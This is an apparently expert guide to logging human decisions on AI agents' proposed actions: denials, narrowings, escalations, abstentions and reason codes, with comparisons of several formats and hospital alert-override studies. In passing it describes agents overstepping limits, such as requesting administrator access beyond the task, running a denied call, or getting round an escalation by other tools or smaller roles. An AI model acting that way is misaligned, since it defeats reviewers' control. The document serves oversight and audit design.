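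The rule is sensible, but it can only establish that a refusal came in time. It can't establish that the software obeyed. In the LangChain failure described earlier, where the software re-evaluates its condition and ignores the reviewer's answer, the log would contain a correctly timed denial of an action that then ran. The label is also just a statement by whatever wrote the record, which at the draft's lowest trust levels can be the agent itself. (Protection against tampering is covered under "Using the records in audits and investigations".)

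A denial needs a second entry, linked to the first, that confirms the call did not run and describes what happened next. For example, the agent may have proposed a narrower role, or the user may have done the job by hand. Without this entry, nobody can tell whether the denial prevented harm or merely delayed legitimate work. Software can find the agent's next proposal through the ID of the user's request, but it may not record what people do outside the agent, so someone may have to add that.

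Microsoft's process for correcting mistakes would also suit denials. Anyone who reverses a decision within 30 days gives a justification, and the system creates a new record linked to the original. The original stays unchanged, so later readers can still see what the reviewer knew at the time. A reversal rate above 2% in any category leads to an investigation.

### The two formats compared

The table shows who or what can supply each field, and how far the two formats cover it.

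| Field | Filled in by | Sharif | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Software | Record, session and agent | Decision, session, agent and trace |
| Times shown and decided | Software | One time per record | Start of the case and decision |
| Agent and model version | Software | Agent required, model optional | Agent only, as part of its name |
| Action and arguments | Software | Tool name and a hash of the arguments | Name of the action and a summary of the request |
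| Agent's stated purpose | Agent | Optional hash of its reasoning | Its reasoning in plain text |
| What the reviewer saw | Software | Optional hash of the context sent with an escalation | No field |
| Reviewer's role and authority | Software | Pseudonym or role | Hashed identity |
| Decision | Reviewer | "Denied", among other outcomes | "Approved" or "rejected" |
| Reason code and list version | Reviewer; software adds the version | Nine codes for machine checks; no list version | No field |
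| Free-text reason | Reviewer | Yes | Yes |
| Policy reference | Software suggests, reviewer confirms | Optional | Policy version |
| What would be acceptable | Reviewer | No field | No field |
| This case or standing rule | Reviewer, with a default | No field | No field |
| Later outcome | Software, sometimes a person | Result record can link back to the authorisation | Result of the action, and linked reversals |

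Sharif's format does more to prove that a record is genuine than to explain a person's decision. Human input goes into an optional object called human_override, which has three fields: the operator's ID, a free-text reason and the action the agent would have taken. The draft bars readable arguments elsewhere but doesn't specify whether that last field may contain them.

The separate deny_reasons list has codes for problems that software can detect, such as a revoked identity, a replayed request or a party under sanctions. None fits the billing denial. The closest, CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED, means the agent lacked permission, but this agent had permission to assign the role, so a person had to stop it. Companies may add their own codes, but the draft defines "denied" as a block by a policy or authorization check, and its example log contains no human decision. Two companies could therefore easily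 record the same human denial differently.

Microsoft's record is much easier to read, and someone could follow the case without opening another system. But it has no reason codes, so anyone who wanted to know why approvers reject requests would have to read through the comments. The only comment in the example, "Justified exception given damage report and customer history", repeats two points from the agent's own recommendation, so a reader can't tell whether the approver opened the damage report.

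### The billing denial, recorded well and badly

The two records of the billing denial below contain invented details. The poor one uses only fields that Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists for a permission decision in Cowork.

| Field | Complete record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record D-4471, tool call C-82, session S-19, user request R-310 | Session S-19, user request R-310 |
| Times (5 October 2026, UTC) | Sent 14:02:10, shown 14:09:31, decided 14:10:16 | 14:10:16 |
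| Versions | Access agent 3.4.1, model 5.2 | – |
| Action and arguments | assign_role: contractor-17, administrator, whole cloud account, no end date | assign_role |
| Agent's stated purpose | "Let the contractor check the cloud bills"; the user had asked for "read-only access to billing" | – |
| What the reviewer saw | Saved copy of the prompt, with the role's list of permissions open | – |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 08, cloud operations; may deny or narrow a role, may not appoint administrators | Email address |
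| Decision | Denied by a person | Reject, source "user_reject" |
| Reason code | Too much access (list version 2) | – |
| Free-text reason | "The contractor needs to read invoices, but this role can delete servers." | – |
| Policy | Access policy 4.2 | – |
| What would be acceptable | "Use the billing-viewer role." | – |
| Applies to | This case only | – |
| Later outcome | Call did not run; agent proposed the billing-viewer role at 14:11:05, approved at 14:12:40 (record A-4472) | – |

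The reviewer contributed a click, a code and sixteen words to the complete record. She also accepted the suggested policy and the default setting, which limits the denial to this case. Software, including the agent, supplied everything else.

The poor record shows that a role assignment was refused at 14:10 and whose session it was. But Anthropic explains that in Cowork, a match with a saved deny rule can get the same label as a fresh "No", so the record can't show that a person made this decision. Anthropic offers this log for monitoring, and a company could combine it with other data. From the log alone, however, an auditor couldn't tell whether an agent had tried to make an outsider an administrator, or whether the user had the authority to decide. A developer couldn't tell a dangerous request from a harmless duplicate, or find out which version of the agent had made it. Nor could anyone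 use the log to tell the employee who wanted the contractor to have access what to request instead.

The poor record could also mislead. When the reviewer approved the agent's proposal to assign the billing-viewer role, the same log would gain a second entry for assign_role, marked "accept". Someone reading the two entries would probably think the reviewer had refused a role assignment and then allowed the same one less than three minutes later, and might reasonably conclude that the reviewer had given in.

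## Recording a modified, narrowed or escalated action

When a reviewer changes an action, some version of it still runs, and the evidence it leaves can mislead. Suppose the agent tries to make the contractor an administrator, and a reviewer changes the billing request to a billing-viewer role for seven days. The cloud account then shows only the sensible role and its end date, so anyone who looks there will think the agent handled the request well.

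### The original, the final version and the difference

The record should contain the action as the agent proposed it, the action as the reviewer approved it, and the difference between them. Software should compute the difference from the arguments, because a reviewer working from memory might write "changed to billing viewer" and leave out the end date. Computed differences also have the same form, so a developer can find every record with a changed role without having to read the reasons.

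Storing the original action, the final version and the difference between them provides a check, even though the original and the difference are enough to work out the final version. If applying the difference to the original doesn't produce the stored final version, either the record is damaged or something altered the action after the reviewer approved it.

Comparing arguments shows that a value changed, but not what the change means. To interpret a change from "administrator" to "billing-viewer", the software must look up what each role permits. Terminal commands are harder to interpret. Many have a "dry run" option, which lists what the command would do without doing it. Deleting that option makes the command shorter but its effect much larger. The software therefore has to compare what the two versions can do. For roles, it should also save the version of the role definitions it used,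 because the company may later let billing viewers do more.

### The dimensions of narrowing

A reviewer can narrow an action's reach along at least seven dimensions. In the billing example, the reviewer edited only the role and the end date, but those two edits changed six of the seven.

| Dimension | As the agent proposed it | As the reviewer narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission level | Administrator, who can read, change and delete | Billing viewer, who can only read |
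| Targets | Servers, users, storage and billing | Billing only |
| Amount | Unlimited spending on new servers | No spending |
| Recipients | The contractor, and anyone the contractor adds as a user | The contractor only |
| Data | Everything in the account, including customer files | Invoices and usage reports |
| Duration | No end date | Ends on 12 October 2026 |
| Number of uses | Any number of sign-ins | Any number of sign-ins until the end date |

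The reviewer could also have limited the number of uses, for instance by ending the access after one sign-in. For other tools, fewer dimensions matter. A payment mostly involves the amount and recipient, and an email mostly involves the recipients and data. Someone has to work out once, for each risky tool, how its arguments affect each dimension. Otherwise, a developer who sees "administrator" change to "billing-viewer" may not realise that the administrator role would have let the contractor give other people access.

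A change can also narrow one dimension and widen another. Suppose the agent had proposed giving the contractor an administrator role for one day, and the reviewer changed it to a billing-viewer role for a month. The contractor would have far less power but could read invoices for weeks after the original access would have ended. That change is a modification but not a narrowing, even if it is sensible. The distinction matters if a company lets reviewers narrow actions alone but wants a second person to agree to other changes. Software should apply the "narrowed" label, and only when no dimension has widened.

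### The override record in CHAP

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), mentioned earlier for its separate abstention event, comes from the company Brightbeam AI and has a detailed format for changed actions. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026), a news item from June, reports that the protocol is royalty-free and is meant to support the human control expected under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

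Under CHAP, people and agents share a workspace. A service called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and logs those it accepts. The agent's output, such as a draft letter or a proposed tool call, goes to a reviewer, who can approve, reject or override it. An override means approving a changed version, so it is a modification, unlike a doctor's override of an alert.

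Shahid and colleagues want an override record to preserve the original version, the resulting version, the difference between them, the reviewer, the rationale, tags, policy references and the time. The tags are short labels that the team agrees on, and one override can have several. In their sample record, a reviewer softens an agent's reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The rationale is "Tone was too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures", and the tags include "tone-warmed".

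The difference is written in JSON Patch, a standard that describes a change as a list of operations. The billing change would need two, one to replace the role and one to set the end date. A "replace" operation gives the new value but not the old one, so a reader needs the original to see what the reviewer objected to. The sample record includes the original only as a hash, the same kind of code that Sharif's format uses for arguments, so the full text has to be kept elsewhere in the log.

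Brightbeam AI's *@brightbeamai/chap-coordinator-mcp*, the documentation for software that runs the protocol, requires a rationale for every override, since the difference can't show why someone made the change. A comment on an approval is optional, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. This has the drawbacks discussed under "Deciding when to ask for a reason". A decision can also include a hash of the content the reviewer saw, and the coordinator refuses the decision if the hash doesn't match the version under review.

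An override in the log does not prove that the changed version ran. The package *chap-ag2*, which connects CHAP to the agent framework AG2, runs a tool call with the reviewer's arguments in newer versions of AG2. Older versions can run a call only with the model's arguments, so the package sends the reviewer's version back to the agent, which has to propose it again for another review. The record therefore needs a second entry, as it does after a denial, to show what ran.

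### Refining a decision or replacing it

CHAP's override record has an optional flag, intent_preserved, which is true if the reviewer refined the agent's decision and false if the reviewer replaced it. Shahid and colleagues included it because refinements and replacements otherwise produce records with the same structure. In one of their examples, a reviewer adds missing policy details to an agent's explanation of an insurance decision but keeps the decision, so the flag is true. In another, a partner at a law firm raises the liability cap in a contract from 12 months' fees to 24 because the client belongs to a group with different terms, and the flag is false.

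Suppose two agents each propose 1,000 role assignments, and reviewers override 100 of each agent's proposals.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Refined the agent's decision | 80 | 20 |
| Replaced the agent's decision | 20 | 80 |
| Usual correction | Adds a missing end date | Gives access to a different system |
| Likely fix | A default end date in the tool | Better information about which system the job requires |

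Agents A and B both have a 10% override rate, but they need different fixes, which isn't clear from the rates alone. If a default end date prevented three-quarters of the refining overrides, Agent A's rate would fall to 4%, but Agent B's would fall only to 8.5%. Agent B keeps choosing the wrong system, perhaps because several have similar names, and an end date wouldn't prevent that. Shahid and colleagues describe a pattern like Agent A's as a delivery problem and one like Agent B's as a judgement problem, and suggest looking for an ambiguous policy or missing context in the second case.

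The flag is harder to apply to a tool call than to a letter. In the billing example, the reviewer refined the agent's decision if that decision was to let the contractor check the bills, but replaced it if the decision was to appoint an administrator. The protocol doesn't settle which reading is right, because it deliberately leaves the flag's meaning open. One workable rule is to compare the final action with the agent's stated purpose, which would make the billing change a refinement. But under that rule "refined" doesn't imply "minor", since the agent's version would have let an outsider delete servers.

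Brightbeam AI's documentation shows how easily the labels can go wrong. In its introductory example, a code-review bot warns about an unused parameter, and a developer calls the warning a false positive and downgrades it. The developer's software marks the change as preserving the bot's intent, although a false positive normally means that the bot was wrong. A sample report has 47 overrides, of which 31 are tagged "false-positive" and only six count as replacing the bot's decision, so at least 25 of the false positives must count as refinements. The numbers are illustrative, but a developer who believed a split like that might improve the wording of the bot's comments when they should be teaching it how the project's code works.

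A default value can also distort the counts. When an application uses *chap-ag2* to record a decision that someone made elsewhere, the flag is true unless the developer's code sets it to false. If the code did so for only half of Agent B's replacements, the log would show 60 refinements and 40 replacements, and Agent B would seem to need the same fix as Agent A. It is safer to leave the flag empty until a person answers the question.

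Software can't determine for reviewers whether a change refines the agent's decision or replaces its judgement, even when it can detect that the change is a narrowing. For example, two reviewers might make the same change to an action's arguments by halving a payment. One does so because the rest isn't due until next month, which refines the agent's decision to pay the bill. The other does so because the company disputes the rest, which replaces the agent's judgement that the bill was correct.

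### What the authors claim for these records

Shahid and colleagues name four uses for an override record. It is an audit record of what changed and why. It is also a supervision signal, because it gives developers a corrected version of the agent's output, where a rejection would show only that the output was wrong. Repeated overrides also serve as a policy signal about missing rules and an adoption signal about disagreement with the agent.

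The last three uses are only as good as the reviewers' judgement, which is why the authors warn, as mentioned earlier, that overrides are not ground truth. They also identify local practice as a problem. If one team always gives contractors seven days of access out of habit, its log will contain hundreds of "corrections" to seven days, and an agent that learned from them would lock out a contractor halfway through a two-week job. The authors still consider it an open research question when overrides can safely be used to improve a model.

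Their paper describes version 0.2 of a draft design and reports no measured benefits. In one of its twelve scenarios, a marketing team counts its override tags, bans three stock openings and sees fewer clichés the next month. This illustrates what the authors hope will happen but isn't evidence that it does. Both working versions of the software come from the project's own repository, and the authors still want an independent team to build a third. They also accept that structured review could overburden people or encourage mechanical approval. Brightbeam AI has since moved to version 0.3, also a public draft, and may make incompatible changes before version 1.0. The fields are worth borrowing, but teams that use them will have to test for themselves whether they lead to better agents.

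### What an escalation has to pass on

If an escalation record contains only "Please check", the account owner has to review the billing request from the beginning, probably with less time and context than the first reviewer had.

The record should start with the question to be decided. The owner can answer "Does this contractor need more than read access to billing?" in one word. CHAP describes a useful model called a whisper, a quick question that an agent asks a person in the middle of a task. It includes a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default answer if nobody replies. In one of the paper's scenarios, a human-resources bot asks whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. If nobody answers in time, the bot should assume the matter needs a case-by-case decision. An escalated action also needs a default, and a risky action should not run if nobody replies.

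The reviewer should next record why they cannot decide, distinguishing a lack of authority from a lack of knowledge. If reviewers keep escalating because only the owner may appoint administrators, the company could send those requests straight to the owner. If they do so because they don't know what the contractor was hired to do, the company should add that information to the approval prompt.

An escalation should go to a named person or role, with a substitute. CHAP also allows a message to go to a group, but each member may assume that another will answer. The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay would do. In the paper's insurance scenario, a claim from someone who has just lost a parent has to reach a senior handler within four hours, whatever the size of the claim.

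The record should also state what the agent may do in the meantime. In the billing example, it can continue unrelated work, but it must not give the contractor access through another tool or by asking for several smaller roles. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether an agent that used one of these workarounds broke an instruction or never received one.

Sometimes an action is escalated after the first reviewer has changed it. Shahid and colleagues describe a case in which a reviewer alters the credit an agent proposed for a customer, and the new amount is large enough to need a second approval. The record has to show that the escalated version is the reviewer's, because a refusal by the second person shouldn't count against the agent.

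Finally, the escalation needs a link to the decision that resolved it. Under CHAP, the outcome of the second approval becomes a separate entry, which the record of the later payment can link to. A reader can then trace the payment to whoever authorised it. An escalation without a link to a decision is still open, and software can search for open escalations every day.

### Keeping abstentions, timeouts and denials apart

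Denials, abstentions and unanswered requests have little in common except that the action doesn't run, so storing all three as "not approved" would hide their differences. With *chap-ag2* in newer versions of AG2, for example, the immediate effect of all three is that the tool call doesn't run and the model receives a message saying so.

| Outcome | Has anyone judged the action? | What should happen next | What a high count may point to |
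|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes, a reviewer decided it should not run | The agent tries something else or stops | Poor proposals |
| Abstention | No, the reviewer stepped aside | Someone else decides | Prompts that go to the wrong people |
| Timeout | No, nobody answered | The software sends the prompt again or drops the action | Too few reviewers or too many prompts |

Suppose reviewers deny 30 of 1,000 approval prompts and abstain from 15, and another 55 expire. If the log records all 100 as "not approved", a developer may conclude that the agent is wrong 10% of the time, although reviewers judged it wrong only 3% of the time. If the company then hires another reviewer and timeouts fall from 55 to 10, the "not approved" rate drops from 10% to 5.5%, and the agent will appear to have improved a great deal although nobody has changed it.

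If a log uses one label for timeouts and denials, an investigator also can't tell which one preceded a retry. The difference matters because an agent that proposes the same action again after a timeout is behaving reasonably, but one that does so after a denial may be ignoring its reviewer.

In the software that Brightbeam AI documents, a reviewer who abstains must give a reason, such as a conflict of interest, and the task stays open so that someone can escalate it or request a new review. A reviewer may also click "approve" after the agent has stopped waiting, so *chap-ag2* withdraws the review when time runs out to keep a late decision from taking effect. But it also sends the agent a response as soon as a reviewer abstains. If a second reviewer approves the action an hour later, the agent's call has already ended, and the agent would have to propose the action again.

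### The billing request, escalated and then narrowed

In the invented records below, the first reviewer escalates the billing request and the account owner narrows it. The tables omit most of the fields these records share with a denial record, such as the model version and the saved copy of the prompt.

| Field | Escalation record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record E-4471, tool call C-82 |
| Escalated by | Reviewer 08, cloud operations, 5 October 2026, 14:11:20 UTC |
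| Version escalated | The agent's own: assign_role, contractor-17, administrator, whole cloud account, no end date |
| Question | "Does this contractor need more than read access to billing? If so, may they be an administrator?" |
| Why this reviewer cannot decide | Knowledge and authority: "I don't know what the contract covers, and only the owner may appoint administrators." |
| Sent to | Cloud account owner; deputy owner from 16:00 |
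| Deadline | 17:00 UTC the same day |
| If nobody answers | The action does not run, and the software records a timeout |
| Meanwhile | The agent may do other work but may not give contractor-17 access by any route |
| Final decision | Narrowed at 15:26:08 (record N-4472) |

The reviewer wrote the question and the explanation. A form could fill in the recipient, the deadline and the default from the company's policy, and software could link the record to the final decision once the owner had made it.

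| Field | Narrowing record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record N-4472, tool call C-82, resolves E-4471 |
| Decided by | Cloud account owner, 5 October 2026, 15:26:08 UTC |
| Original action | assign_role: contractor-17, administrator, whole cloud account, no end date |
| Final action | assign_role: contractor-17, billing-viewer, whole cloud account, ends 12 October 2026 |
| Computed difference | Role: administrator to billing-viewer. End date: none to 12 October 2026 |
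| Kind of change | Narrowing; software found no dimension that had grown (role definitions version 31) |
| Intent preserved | Yes; the agent's stated purpose was "Let the contractor check the cloud bills" |
| Reason code | Too much access (list version 2) |
| Free-text reason | "The contract covers reading invoices only and ends on 12 October." |
| Policy | Access policy 4.2 |
| Applies to | This case only |
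| What ran | The final action, unchanged, at 15:26:11 |

An escalated action has two decision records, so anyone calculating rates should count tool calls, not records. Suppose reviewers handle 50 high-risk actions, escalate ten of them and eventually narrow 15 of the 50. The log will contain 60 decision records. The true narrowing rate is 30%, but dividing by the number of records gives 25%, and the error will grow as reviewers escalate more.

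## Reason codes and free text

In the narrowing record above, the reason appears twice, as the code "Too much access" and as a sentence about the contractor's contract. The code comes from a list, and a bad list produces bad records even when reviewers are careful. Hospitals have been writing such lists for medication alerts for years, with little coordination, and their lists show several mistakes to avoid.

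### The lists that hospitals use

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists of override reasons that ten US clinical sites used in 2016. Clinicians there saw about 3.1 million drug interaction alerts and overrode 91% of them. The ten lists contained 177 different reasons. Most sites offered fewer than ten, including two that offered only three, while one site offered 100. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories by repeatedly grouping similar ones.

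| Category | Different reasons | Sites offering one | Share of recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 7 | 5 | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | 22 | 9 | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 14 | 9 | 18% |
| Patient tolerated previously | 5 | 5 | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 4 | 3 | 5% |
| Not related to drug interactions | 89 | 7 | 4% |
| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | 9 | 4 | 3% |
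| Not ordering a medication | 6 | 2 | 3% |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 4 | 3 | 0.6% |
| See comments | 4 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Order is urgent | 11 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Error in data | 2 | 2 | 0.1% |

Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor overriding an interaction alert could select "Patient is NOT Pregnant" or "Insurance information incorrect". Many sites used one list for every kind of alert, either because their software allowed only one or because nobody had set up separate lists. Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons almost 85,000 times, which convinced Wright and colleagues that some people pick a reason without believing it. The true number of careless choices is probably higher, because there is no way to tell whether someone chose a relevant reason carelessly.

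The shares in the table largely reflect the 16 options on one site's menu, because that site, which required a reason for every override, supplied about two-thirds of the recorded reasons. No category was available at every site, so clinicians at some sites couldn't choose "will monitor", for example.

A short list of reasons doesn't ensure that people will give one. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides, and both extremes came from the sites with only three options. Clinicians at the site with 100 options gave a reason for about 12%.

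Wright and colleagues make eight recommendations. Four would improve the alerts themselves: match the interruption to the severity of the risk, show the relevant test results, let clinicians order monitoring from the alert, and let them cancel either drug there. The other four concern reasons. Clinicians should see a small number of accurate reasons that fit the particular interaction, and be able to give a code, a comment or both. The software should pass their reasoning on to colleagues, and anyone who chooses "defer to pharmacist" should have to name the pharmacist, who must then approve the order. Clinicians should also be able to send feedback to the people who maintain the alerts, and get a reply. These recommendations are expert opinion, and the researchers had no data on which reasons had proved useful.

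Many of the hospital codes were also promises to do something, such as run extra blood tests, but choosing the code didn't order the tests. Someone reviewing an agent's actions could just as easily pick "will check afterwards" and then forget, so the software should create a task for the check when the reviewer picks that code.

### Reasons that the next reader can use

A relevant reason can still be no help to the next person who reads it. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for US military veterans. Doctors entered their reasons as free text, which the software sent to the pharmacist who checked the prescription. They had to give a reason for overriding alerts about the most serious interactions, but 53% of those reasons were blank, possibly because the software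 accepted a press of the space bar.

Two pharmacists rated a reason as useful if it showed that the doctor knew about the drug interaction and had done something to reduce the harm. About 43% of the reasons that doctors wrote for serious interactions met this standard. One of the most common reasons was that the patient was already taking the combination. The pharmacists accepted it only if the doctor added that the patient had tolerated the drugs, because otherwise a pharmacist would have to contact the doctor to find out. About half of these entries said so.

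"The contractor already has access" has the same gap, since it omits whether the earlier access was right. A code can include the missing detail in its wording, as in "has taken both drugs without problems".

Grizzle and colleagues suggested menus, and *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested one. In a simulation, twenty prescribers used both the old form, which had a text box, and a new form with a menu. The number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three with the menu, and the prescribers rated the new form as more efficient. But five had trouble finding it at first, and three thought they could no longer override the alert. If a reviewer at an approval prompt similarly believed they couldn't deny the action, that would do far more damage than a vague reason.

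The result also doesn't show that the menu alone improved the answers, because Russ and colleagues changed the form's timing and navigation too. They chose the menu's options themselves, so it isn't surprising that more of the answers met their criteria. With a menu, people can pick a well-worded reason they don't mean when they would otherwise have typed a vague but true one.

Reason codes are safer to build from what people write when they have no menu to choose from. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (2015) describes this approach at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, for alerts about drugs outside the hospital's approved list. A random sample of 5,000 overrides contained more than 1,150 different reasons. The researchers revised their categories over several rounds until nine were enough, and a pharmacist and a physician who sorted the reasons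 agreed almost perfectly. A team with a new agent could do the same on a smaller scale by collecting a few hundred written reasons from its reviewers before fixing any codes.

### Eleven codes for denied and changed actions

A team without those sentences has to start from a draft list of reason codes. The untested list below adapts the hospital categories that still make sense when a person stops an AI agent, and adds the kinds of mistake in the billing example.

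| Code | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's error** | | |
| Wrong target | The action is right but aimed at the wrong person, file or account | Gives access to another contractor with the same surname |
| Excessive scope | The target is right, but the action reaches further than the task needs | Makes someone an administrator so that they can read invoices |
| Misread request | The action would not do what the user asked | Closes a customer's account instead of their support ticket |
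| Missing evidence | The agent has not checked a fact that it could have checked | Pays for goods without looking for a delivery note |
| Breaks a rule | None of the above, but a written rule given to the agent forbids the action | Sends a contract without the required disclaimer |
| **Not the agent's error** | | |
| Bad timing | The action would be fine later | Restarts a server during an outage that the agent could not see |
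| Plans changed | The user no longer wants the action, or someone has already done it | The contractor resigned this morning |
| Faulty information | A record or tool gave the agent a wrong answer | The staff directory lists a former manager |
| No authority | The reviewer may not make this decision | Only the account owner may appoint administrators |
| Not enough to judge | The reviewer cannot tell whether the action is right | The prompt does not name the role |
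| **Either** | | |
| None of these | The reviewer has to write a sentence | |

The two main groups of codes differ in whether the agent could have known better from the information and tools it had. If a reviewer denies a server restart because of an outage, and the agent could have read about the outage on a status page, the code is "Missing evidence", not "Bad timing". Suppose reviewers deny 30 of 1,000 proposed actions, and 12 of the denials have codes from the second group, where the agent could not have known better. The agent was then wrong 1.8% of the time rather than 3%, and improving the agent would not have prevented the other 12 denials.

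If several codes fit, the reviewer should choose the one highest on the list. The administrator role is too broad and also breaks the access policy, so the reviewer chooses "Excessive scope" and enters the policy in the record's policy field.

The wording on the screen can vary while the stored code stays the same. "Excessive scope" might appear as "Too much access" for a role, "Amount too high" for a payment and "Too many recipients" for an email. Reviewers see the tailored reasons that Wright and colleagues recommend, and developers can still count them under one code. A product with separate buttons for escalation and abstention can also move "No authority" and "Not enough to judge" to those buttons, which leaves nine codes for a denial. If the only choices are approve and deny, all 11 codes have to stay, or reviewers who lack authority will have to pick an untrue reason.

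Approvals above the risk level need different codes, and the hospital categories fit well here. The three largest become "Not risky in this case", "Risk worth taking" and "Will check afterwards".

### Testing whether people use the codes the same way

If two reviewers would give the same denial different codes, the counts depend on who was working that day. To find out, a team can have two people code the same denials separately and see how often they agree. But some of that agreement is luck, especially if one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

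kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people code the same 100 denials, and each puts 50 under "Excessive scope", 30 under "Missing evidence" and five under each of four other codes. If they had assigned the codes at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "Excessive scope" 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the time. "Missing evidence" adds 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the other four codes add 0.05 × 0.05 each, or 1% in total. Chance agreement is therefore 35%. If they agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

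The correction for chance can be large. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents ask before acting, two people judged whether each of 200 tool calls carried out the intended action. They agreed on 97.0% of the calls, but kappa was only 0.687, about the same as in the example above with 80% agreement. Both said yes to nearly every call, so they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance.

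A sample of 100 denials gives only a rough estimate of kappa. The 95% confidence interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.57 to 0.81, so a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 is not a good reason for a team to rewrite its list of reason codes.

Looking at which codes people confuse helps more. Suppose eight of the 20 disagreements are between "Missing evidence" and "Not enough to judge", four in each direction. Merging the two codes would raise agreement to 88% and kappa to about 0.81, but a developer would no longer know what to fix, because "Missing evidence" indicates a problem with the agent and "Not enough to judge" usually indicates a problem with the prompt. It would be better to clarify the definitions and test the codes again.

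People may find it harder to agree on why an action is wrong than on whether it is wrong. In Pochampally's main study, three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios and chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. It fell to 0.437 when they also had to agree on which of the other three responses was right.

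Agreement between raters varied widely in the hospital figures. The pharmacist and physician in Boston reached a kappa of 0.989. Grizzle and colleagues' two raters reached 0.86 overall, but only 0.42 in their first round on whether reasons were useful. All four people were sorting written reasons as part of a study. A reviewer has less time when an agent is waiting and there are a dozen more prompts to answer, so the test should include codes that reviewers chose during real work.

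### Codes and sentences compared

| | Reason code | Free-text reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Immediate | Someone has to sort the reasons first |
| Search | Finds every record with the code, whatever the details | Finds details such as a role or supplier, but misses other wordings |
| Unforeseen causes | Hidden under the nearest code or "None of these" | Visible to anyone who reads the reasons |
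| Effort for the reviewer | About two seconds, if the list is short | About 20 seconds |
| Privacy | Contains no personal data | May contain names, health details or passwords |
| Ambiguity | One phrase covers many different cases | Depends on how carefully the reviewer writes |

The best argument for codes is that they are easier to count. Grizzle and colleagues had to read 15,848 differently worded reasons to sort them into 14 categories, whereas Wright and colleagues only had to sort 177 options before they could count two million coded reasons. Codes are also easier to search, because people writing free text describe the same reason in different words. A search for "delete" will find "this role can delete servers" but not "he could wipe our machines". Free text is better for looking into a single case, though, because an investigator can't use a code to find the one denial that mentions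 a particular supplier.

Codes also protect privacy better than free text. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect free text because their earlier work had found that it often contained patients' health information and sometimes passwords. Several sites agreed to take part only if they could share anonymous totals. People reviewing an agent's actions could also enter sensitive information, so fewer people should be able to read the free text than the codes.

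Override counts can show where to look but not always why the overrides happen, and better codes won't remove that limit. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined six months of overrides at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Only 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of the overrides. One of the 11, about isolating infectious patients, had risen sharply in April 2023, and the team couldn't tell why from the dashboards. A panel of more than 30 experts didn't know the alert, and a technical group found no fault in it and no recent change to it. The team then interviewed staff and managers, who described several causes, including that the hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

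Al Wahsh and colleagues counted overrides rather than reason codes. Codes might have narrowed the search for an explanation, but nobody writing the list in advance would have included "we have stopped wearing masks".

### Finding causes that nobody put on the menu

A student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed that some comments sounded angry, and some of the alerts that had prompted them turned out to be broken. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked systematically whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts.

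Over nearly two years, 282 of the hospitals' rules triggered an alert, and 120 of these received at least ten comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 comments in all, and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the conclusions. They classified a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared when, under the rule's logic, it shouldn't have. By that strict standard, 62 rules were broken. Another 13 worked as designed but didn't account for something important in the patient's record. These 75 faulty rules were more than a quarter of all 282, and there may have been others among the rules with fewer than ten comments.

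The comments often revealed a fault in an alert and explained it. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking one, and doctors replied with comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the hospital's drug list had it in a separate class that the rule didn't check. Another alert prompted doctors to check blood levels of a drug for patients who were using it only as eye drops. A count of overrides would have shown that doctors disliked these alerts, but not that a drug was in the wrong class.

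Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of ranking the rules so that staff could read the most promising comments first.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 50% |
| How often an alert received a comment | 8 | 48.7% |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation from a "cranky" list | 16 | 72.3% |
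| Share of comments flagged by a trained text classifier | 17 | 73.8% |

What people wrote in their comments was useful, but how often they commented was not. The classifier needed a researcher to label ten comments for every rule and did barely better than the word list. The hospitals did not use either method to replace reading the comments. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so staff now get all of the previous day's comments by email, with the cranky ones highlighted.

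This evidence applies to agents better than most of the hospital studies do. In an override, the roles are reversed because the software is checking the doctor's decision. But the doctor who wrote about carvedilol was explaining what a machine got wrong, as a reviewer does when denying an agent's action.

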